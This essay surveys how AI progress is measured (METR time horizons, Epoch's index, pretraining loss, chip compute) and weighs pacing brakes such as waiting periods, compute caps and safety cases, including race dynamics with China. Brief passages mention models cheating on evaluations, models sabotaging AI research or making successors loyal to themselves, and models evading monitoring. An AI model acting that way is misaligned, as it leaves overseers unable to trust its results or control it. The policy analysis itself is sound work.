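The model is equally likely to succeed or fail when the right side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). If *a* is 6, *b* is 1 and length is measured in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. That model would complete about 73 per cent of 32-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 128-minute ones. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

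From 2019 to 2025, the best horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Much real work has no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in the same update that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The human times also come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week, so someone who already knew it might need much less than 27 hours.

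A set of test tasks, or *benchmark*, saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer show which of them is better. METR's previous benchmark was nearly saturated by early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but after this result thought the forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours, measured on different tasks, is close to the original forecast.

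*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Harder tasks would postpone the problem, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. If the best model's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then in about 16 months a task as long as the horizon will take a person more than 3.6 months of full-time work, and the horizon will have doubled again before anyone finishes it.

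### An index of test scores

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare a model that took mostly hard tests with one that took mostly easy ones. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the scores are harder to interpret than hours of human work. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, but that number does not correspond to any particular thing a model can do.

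From April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as it had in the previous two years. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024. Companies were then starting to rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The three that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

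Fist and Khan noted that, as of August 2026, Epoch's index showed no recent speed-up, but Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5 model suggested that the company's latest models were on a new, faster trend. METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

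*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers one way to reconcile these findings. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not combine into a fourfold speedup of the frontier. Anthropic may have got its gains from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

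*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR gives AI itself a larger role, guessing that its help with research accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. The difference matters for pacing because a late gain from a known method may not happen again, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could produce further accelerations. A steeper rise in test scores is consistent with both explanations.

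### How well models predict text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a stage called *pretraining*. Reinforcement learning comes later. To calculate the *pretraining loss*, they show the model text it has not seen, note the probability *p* it assigns to each token that comes next, and average −ln *p*. If the model always assigns the right token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69, and if it assigns 0.6, its loss is 0.51. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

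In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reported the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on samples of the company's own code. He proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other fits give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

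Part of the reason is that the earlier trend was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the average rate since late 2022, roughly 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the underlying rate than the present one, which is about three times as high and probably temporary. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, and OpenAI's backlog cannot explain that.

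The larger weakness of pretraining loss is that it leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

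The opposite happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning to reach an answer. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from better reasoning at first and from better pretraining later. Test scores, which benefit from both, could then have risen steadily.

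### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest of the four measures to count. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Sales growth slowed while the other three measures sped up.

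Chip sales measure an input to AI progress. They do not show how developers divide computing power between research and serving customers, or how much capability they get from each chip. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of computing power, which chip sales do not measure.

| Measure | Latest reading | Has it sped up? |
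|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Yes, from about seven months in 2019–2025 |
| Epoch's index | Rising almost twice as fast as before April 2024 | Not recently, as of August 2026 |
| Anthropic's version of the index | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling by 0.156 a year | Yes, about sevenfold since February 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Doubling every nine months | No, growth has slowed since 2023 |

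### Unreleased models and gaming

Most published measurements are of models that anyone can use. If a company had an unreleased model two months ahead of the public frontier, a doubling time of 3.6 months would imply a time horizon of about 40 hours instead of 27. The public would not see the extra progress until the model was released and tested. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it does not test all of them.

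Giving evaluators inside access helps, but it does not make all their evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for this estimate because Anthropic removed it from the published version, saying that it could help competitors.

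A measure may also become less reliable once a government uses it as a limit. Companies now want high scores, and METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model cheated to get one. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look weaker than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite.

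An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to object if a company changed how it divides text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, since there can be good reasons for both. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, provided a competent third party enforces it and closes loopholes as they appear.

### Three meanings of half speed

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what counts as a constant speed. A 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows to 27 × 2^(12/3.6) = 272 hours in a year. Its speed is constant in doublings per month but rises tenfold in hours per month, from 5.7 hours added in the first month to 58 in the thirteenth.

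If a government ordered companies to progress at half speed, they could take this to mean half as many doublings, half the hours that the present trend would add, or half the hours now added each month.

| Rule | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 272 hours | 2,743 hours | None |
| Half as many doublings | 86 hours | 272 hours | 12 months |
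| Half as many added hours as on the present trend | 150 hours | 1,385 hours | 3.5 months |
| Half of today's monthly gain in hours | 61 hours | 96 hours | 17 months |

The third rule delays progress by less than one doubling time, or 3.6 months, however long it lasts, because the horizon is always more than half of what it would have been. The last rule becomes stricter relative to the trend every year and is eventually close to a halt.

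The right scale depends on how danger grows with capability. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at some unknown horizon between 27 and 2,743 hours. If each doubling in that range is equally likely to reach the dangerous horizon, a year on the present trend has a 50 per cent chance of reaching it, and a year with half as many doublings has a 25 per cent chance. If each added hour is equally likely to reach it instead, the chances are only 9 and 2 per cent, because even on the present trend almost all of the hours would be added in the second year. Someone who thinks in doublings should therefore want to slow down now, while someone who thinks in hours could wait most of a year, provided that a slowdown would take effect immediately when needed.

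The choice of unit also affects how dangerous haste is. If step hazard, the risk of each advance, adds up each month in proportion to the square of the speed of progress, then a year from now on the present trend, the monthly hazard would be unchanged if we measure progress in doublings, but a hundred times as high if we measure it in hours.

Nguyen and Fithian have evidence that doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps either. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between about two and thirty minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above thirty minutes,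 doublings were close to equal steps, but nobody knows whether that will hold for tasks that take people weeks.

Difficulty still doesn't measure danger, because a model that is only slightly better overall could be much better at designing a virus or hiding its actions. Loss has the same problem. After seeing OpenAI's chart, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. According to oaoage, Anthropic therefore wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear, but a government would still have to decide how much of each is too much.

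### Setting policy with a faulty gauge

Central banks have long had to act on poor measurements. One is the *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and its potential output, the most it could produce without pushing up inflation. Nobody can observe potential output, and economists revise their estimates of it for years afterwards.

In *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003), the economist Athanasios Orphanides examined the estimates that American policymakers had in the 1970s. They had not realised that productivity growth had slowed, so they thought the economy had much more room to expand than it did. Orphanides found that a standard rule for setting interest rates, using those estimates, would have recommended policy about as loose as the policy that led to high inflation. For example, if slack is overestimated by five points, an otherwise sensible rule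 that cuts the rate by half a point for every point of slack sets it 2.5 points too low.

One response, from Bernanke, is to react less strongly to noisy data. If a regulator's earlier forecast and a new measurement are equally reliable, the best estimate lies halfway between them. This applies whether the new measurement shows progress slowing or speeding up.

Another response is to rely on changes instead of levels. If each reading has an error with variance *σ*², and the errors in successive readings have a correlation of *ρ*, then the error in the measured change has a variance of

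2(1 − *ρ*)·*σ*².

If two readings each have error variance *σ*², and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the error in the change between them has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). This is a fifth of *σ*² when *ρ* is 0.9, because most of the error is the same in both readings and cancels, and twice *σ*² when *ρ* is zero. A measured change is more accurate than a measured level only if *ρ* is above one half.

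ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic mistake about how long tasks take people could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because a mistake that affects all models alike does not change the growth between them. However, METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

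Errors that differ from model to model do not cancel when two models are compared. If two readings were as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6, and their errors were independent, the standard error of the change between them would be about 1.3 doublings, or almost five months of progress at the present rate. A regulator could probably tell over a year or two whether companies had kept to a limit on doublings, but not from one quarter to the next.

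Orphanides and John Williams turned the idea of relying on changes into a rule for central banks in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (2002). In a simple form,

change in interest rate = *A* × (inflation − target) − *B* × (change in unemployment).

A bank can follow this rule without knowing the ideal level of unemployment or interest rates. Orphanides and Williams also found that underestimating the errors in estimates of those levels does considerably more harm than overestimating them, so a bank that is unsure how accurate its estimates are should assume they are poor.

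The rule works because its first term responds to the level of inflation, so it gives less support than it seems to for regulating the speed of AI when nobody knows which level is dangerous. Suppose the tenant with the radiator valve now has a thermometer that reads three degrees too high. If she relies on it, she will sit at 17°C every evening. If she instead turns the valve up a little whenever she feels cold and down whenever she feels hot, she will end up comfortable without knowing the temperature. The central bank uses inflation as the tenant uses her sense of cold and heat. If the interest rate is too low, inflation stays above target and the rule keeps raising the rate.

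A limit on doublings alone is like the rule without its first term. It would slow the approach to a dangerous level, but capabilities would eventually pass that level, and the rule would not then tighten the limit.

Regulators could add a term for AI by tightening the limit after serious incidents, such as July's attack by OpenAI's agents, and relaxing it after quiet periods. An adaptive speed limit, which stops rising after bad news, has such a term. The term helps only if harm starts small and becomes visible soon enough. Inflation one point too high does modest damage and appears in the statistics within months, but the first clear sign that AI had become too capable might be a catastrophe.

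Carl Walsh's *Speed Limit Policies* (2003) is mainly about expectations, though it sounds even closer to pacing. Walsh considered a central bank that tries to stabilise inflation and the *change* in the output gap instead of the gap itself. If output is two points below potential after the bank has tightened policy to reduce inflation, an ordinary central bank wants to close the gap at once. A bank that dislikes rapid changes closes it slowly, so its policy stays tight for longer. Firms that expect this raise their prices less in the first place. The advantage depends on firms looking ahead when they set prices, which has no close counterpart in AI research.

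Walsh's policy may be more useful for the way it accounts for capacity. The change in the output gap is the growth of output minus the growth of what the economy can sustain, so the bank does not object to fast growth when capacity is growing equally fast. The equivalent for AI would limit how fast capabilities grow relative to people's ability to control them. Ten doublings in a year could then be acceptable if methods of control kept up, and even one could be too many if they had stalled. Enforcing this limit would require a measure of how well people can control AI, which is further off than an agreed measure of capability.

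## What proposed brakes would do, and how rivals change the answer

A government can slow AI research by restricting which AI models researchers use, how much computing power they have, or when a training run may begin. These rules don't require measuring capability, and auditors could check them more easily than a limit on capability. But hardly anyone has tried them, so estimates of how much they would slow progress come from computer models and rough calculations.

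### Waiting periods and delayed training runs

In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out how a law could enforce a wait. The clock would start when the company sent an auditor a short code identifying the exact version of the model. Until the wait ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing, though it could go on training it. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. The auditor could release a version early in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that was already doing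 damage.

Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians, and the simulated outcomes vary widely. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

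Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study a later milestone, superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

A simplified example shows why the delay can still be longer than the wait. Let *A* be the amount of research that AI models can do, and suppose they do all of it. Without a wait, *A* grows at a rate of *r* a month. With a wait of *L* months, today's progress depends on the models of *L* months ago:

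*A*′(*t*) = *r*·*A*(*t* − *L*).

Growth then settles at a lower rate *g*, which satisfies *g* = *r*·*e*^(−*gL*). If *A* would otherwise double every six months, a two-month wait lengthens the doubling time to 7.3 months. An eightfold gain then takes almost 22 months instead of 18. This delay is nearly twice the wait because each improvement starts contributing late, which delays the next one too.

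If *A* would otherwise double every three months, an eightfold gain takes 12.5 months instead of 9. The delay, about three and a half months, is slightly shorter but a much larger share of the total. Delaying the gain by a full year in the slower case would require a wait of about seven months. That is closer to what Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed earlier in *How to pace the US frontier*, which was to allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months before. They add that a long lag would postpone when models could sabotage AI research or make their successors loyal to themselves.

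Delaying a training run slows AI progress much less if other research continues, because researchers can spend the delay running experiments and improving the design of the model they will train. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

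In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but he revised that figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver should stop.

### Caps on computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the totals before publication. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of the company's computing power, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

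They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research makes progress accelerate sharply, by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a company's total computing power doubles every six months, 15 per cent of it will equal the 64 per cent now used for research in 12.6 months. The cap therefore sets research back by about a year in computing power, but the amount available to researchers keeps growing. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lower the percentage each year or cap the total amount.

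The boundary between capability research and other work is hard to draw. Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models even slightly more capable as capability research, including safety research with that side effect, but admit that they have no crisp definition. To get around this problem, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so any company that used that share to improve its models would also help its competitors.

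Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculated that moving computing power from serving customers to safety research could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any advance in capabilities. The result depends on the same uncertain assumptions about the value of safety research as Gan's work on deadlines.

How much a cap slows progress depends on how much of that progress needs computing power. In a simple model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), better algorithms come from experiments that need chips, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. But the model excludes by assumption the outcome that supporters of pacing most want to prevent, a runaway acceleration through better software alone.

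*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used to train two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For those that took substantial compute to develop, the amount needed doubled each year, so a fixed cap on compute would block more of them over time. Innovations that need less compute would remain possible, and Barnett is sceptical of relying on caps alone.

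*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. The post recommends using both if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

### Thresholds tied to safety evidence

A *safety case* is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under a rule based on safety cases, outside auditors would judge the argument, and the company would have to stop development if they found it unconvincing. Progress could be fast as long as models were clearly safe. Lifland and colleagues thought in August that a risk limit of this kind would be the best system in the long run. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient.

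Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve models, and dangerous ones might go ahead with official approval. Safety-case-based pacing also overlooks dangers that do not come from using a model, such as theft of the method for building one.

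Westover also objects that the brake may work more slowly than expected. For the same reason, a driver heading for a cliff should not wait until she is near the edge to brake, even if she knows exactly where it is. Westover would start with a blunter limit, such as a six-month lag on the models used in research, while researchers develop better ways of assessing risk. Westover accepts that a safety-case rule could also hold back a safe model for too long, but considers this a smaller problem.

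### How far to trust the estimates

| Brake | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
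| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15 per cent cap on capability research | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model too, so their similar result is not independent confirmation. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one assumption in a model derived from the group's. In the group's version, AI's research judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 rate. ronbodkin kept that rate for judging which small experiments will work at scale, but assumed that AI's judgement of which results will matter in real use improves only a sixth as fast. This moved the forecast for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month change that is larger than any delay in the table.

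If ronbodkin is right, AI will contribute less to research for some time, so a waiting period would slow progress less and be less necessary. Either way, a company could weaken the waiting period by switching to models just below the threshold or mislabeling its research. In Brainard's calculation, uncertainty about a restriction's effects is a reason to make it lighter, though uncertainty about AI itself can outweigh that reason.

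None of the brakes Anthropic has adopted comes close to providing the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Even the legal wait he proposes would fall well short in these models. The cap might provide a year, but Larsen and Dean think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

### Slowing or pausing in practice

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI development and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing appeals to him because governments could match the pace of development to what institutions can handle. But he thinks nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets supporters claim benefits that would never appear and opponents attack plans that nobody has proposed.

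A common objection to a halt is that chips and ideas would pile up during it and capabilities would leap forward when it ended. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. A government could end a halt in stages. A cap has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company's capability researchers went back overnight from 15 to 64 per cent of its computing power, they would have more than four times as much as the day before.

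Supporters of pacing also point out that a halt is hard to time. Researchers would have only weak models to study if it came too early, and the danger would already have arrived if it came too late. A slowdown can begin now and run for years. Critics reply that the right speed is just as hard to choose as the right date. But a government can correct the speed as it learns more, whereas a halt that starts after a catastrophe is useless. This favours starting some restriction early, though that restriction could equally be a halt.

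What researchers would learn in the meantime matters more. Slow progress gives them a series of new models to study, which is an advantage if they learn most from each one early on. Supporters of a halt reply that researchers still have plenty of work to do on existing models and on theory. If that work ran out, a government could allow slow progress again. The choice then depends on whether researchers lack time or new models, and they could lack time now and new models later.

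A halt is probably easier to enforce than a 15 per cent cap. Under the cap, an auditor would have to decide whether each of thousands of jobs improves capabilities. The simplest halt that Lifland and colleagues describe avoids this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Stopping only the large training runs would be even easier to check, but the estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests it would achieve little while other research continued.

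Resuming AI development after a halt is harder than continuing it at a slower pace, because someone has to decide that it is safe, and the people who want to resume have to make their case first. A slowdown avoids that decision, which is convenient for governments but dangerous, because slow progress will eventually pass a dangerous level unless someone stops it.

### Races between companies

The analysis so far has assumed that one decision-maker sets the pace for everyone. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement would be so difficult.

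Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the problem in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out. Each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety lowers a team's score, and the highest score wins. The winner gets 1, the losers get 1 − *e*, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If equally capable teams all choose safety *S*, each expects

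*S*/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)·(1 − *e*)·*S*.

If two teams each have a safety of 0.9 and *e* is 0.5, each expects a payoff of 0.675. If one team lowers its safety to 0.88, it is certain to win and expects 0.88. The other team has the same incentive, so each undercuts the other until little safety remains. If *e* is zero, neither team minds who wins, and both do better by staying at 0.9.

Companies can also race by moving resources from safety to speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides scarce resources between the two. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Beyond a certain number of companies, they all race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources or ways for companies to commit themselves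 can help in some circumstances. However, a merger would reduce competition in everything else these companies sell.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated that three racing companies would take 18 months to get through the same dangerous period as in Gan's work on deadlines, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. They race because each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 4.1 per cent.

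The 18 months is an assumption, since Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would behave this way. The benefit of the extra time also depends on how productive safety research is. Comparing the policies is more informative than looking at the exact risks. If one company alone slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost. If companies keep racing but must each devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety, the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which includes safety audits but no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

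Companies may still slow down without government intervention if they fear the same disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time while safety improves at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. In this model, pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

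Suppose that safety improves at half the top speed of development, and that at top speed a company's own progress raises its profits by 20 per cent a year while its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent. If both companies race, each company's profits grow by 10 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent if both slow to half speed to keep pace with safety. If one company slows to half speed while the other races, it gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth, because its own progress adds only 10 points instead of 20.

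These gains determine how the companies behave if getting ahead of safety carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. If that risk is below 5 per cent, both companies race. Above 10 per cent, pacing is stable but constant racing is not. Between 5 and 10 per cent, either can last. Both companies would prefer to pace together, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to race regardless. A credible announcement or a temporary rule might then be enough to move them from racing to pacing.

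Secrecy makes this harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15 per cent and a disaster risk of 6 per cent a year, pacing can last if new models become public within about two years. If the risk is 5.2 per cent, they have to become public within about five months. So when the risk is only just high enough to justify restraint, a few months of hidden progress can prevent that restraint.

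Trust matters as well as visibility. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that cannot restart once they stop and that suspect their rival may never stop. They race until disaster strikes if trust is low enough, and almost always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can do harm, because each company is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. Only very fast detection removes that temptation.

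In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A game cannot reproduce the stakes of real AI development, but the result suggests that a company or country that is losing may be the hardest to slow down.

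### The American lead over China

If American companies slow down, Chinese companies may catch up. Westover puts the American lead at several months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at a few months in research but about nine to one in computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

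If Chinese progress continued at the same speed, an American lead of several months could absorb most of the delay from a 60 to 90-day wait, but not the full year from a 15 per cent cap. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese progress to slow too, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and can steal American methods. They would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

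Parrack argues that computing power is the more important advantage. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research speed grows less than proportionally with the number of chips, this might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. The company could therefore slow down considerably and still keep up.

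The 15 per cent cap is a test of this argument. Suppose a Chinese company puts 64 per cent of its computing power into capability research, like Larsen and Dean's example company. An American company with 3.5 times as much computing power, but limited to using 15 per cent of it for capability research, would have 18 per cent less for that research than its rival. By Parrack's estimate of how chips affect speed, its research would go about 10 per cent more slowly. An existing lead would shrink by roughly one month every ten months, so the cap looks tolerable for a few years, but not indefinitely.

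The calculation would be less favourable if China pooled its chips in one project, obtained more of them despite export controls, or stole the most advanced American models. Parrack considers the first two possibilities. He also thinks one reason for pacing is that it gives time to improve security, because a lead is worth little if spies can take it overnight. He adds that haste has drawbacks too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months by October.

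Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. This reasoning supports only a limited slowdown, because almost any lead will run out if safety requires many years of very slow progress.

### Whether rivals could slow down together

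China has so far accepted little that would slow AI. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and towards further cooperation. A hotline could help each government learn about accidents, but it would not limit either side's research.

Small mutual limits may be easier to accept than a mutual halt because each side risks less if the other cheats. Suppose two countries agree to halt, but one secretly continues at full speed. If the cheating takes six months to discover, the honest country loses six months of its lead. If they had instead agreed to go at 80 per cent of full speed, it would lose a fifth of that, or about five weeks. Each round of honest behaviour could build trust for a stricter limit. No such agreement exists between the United States and China, so applying this reasoning to them is an inference.

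Small limits also make cheating harder to detect. A country that secretly develops AI at full speed instead of the agreed 80 per cent looks much like one whose researchers have made unusually good progress that year. If the cheating takes two years to discover, the honest country loses almost five months of progress. Audited records of computing power would help, provided each country let the other's inspectors check them.

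The pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has the side that is behind race until it draws level, while the leader slows down enough to let it catch up. They think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Amodei wants coordination with China but also wants to keep the export controls that hold China back. China has less reason to slow down if a limit would lock in its present disadvantage, but the United States has less reason to agree to a limit if it must give up its lead first.

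The AI Futures Project, which wants an immediate pause followed by an international deal, doubts that a gradual start would be enough. Lifland does not expect that anyone, even with help from AI, will know with high confidence within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks many years of slow progress are necessary, and the American lead would not last that long. Westover adds that a company's promise to stop at some future danger point is hard to believe, and that waiting until then may leave too little time to negotiate.

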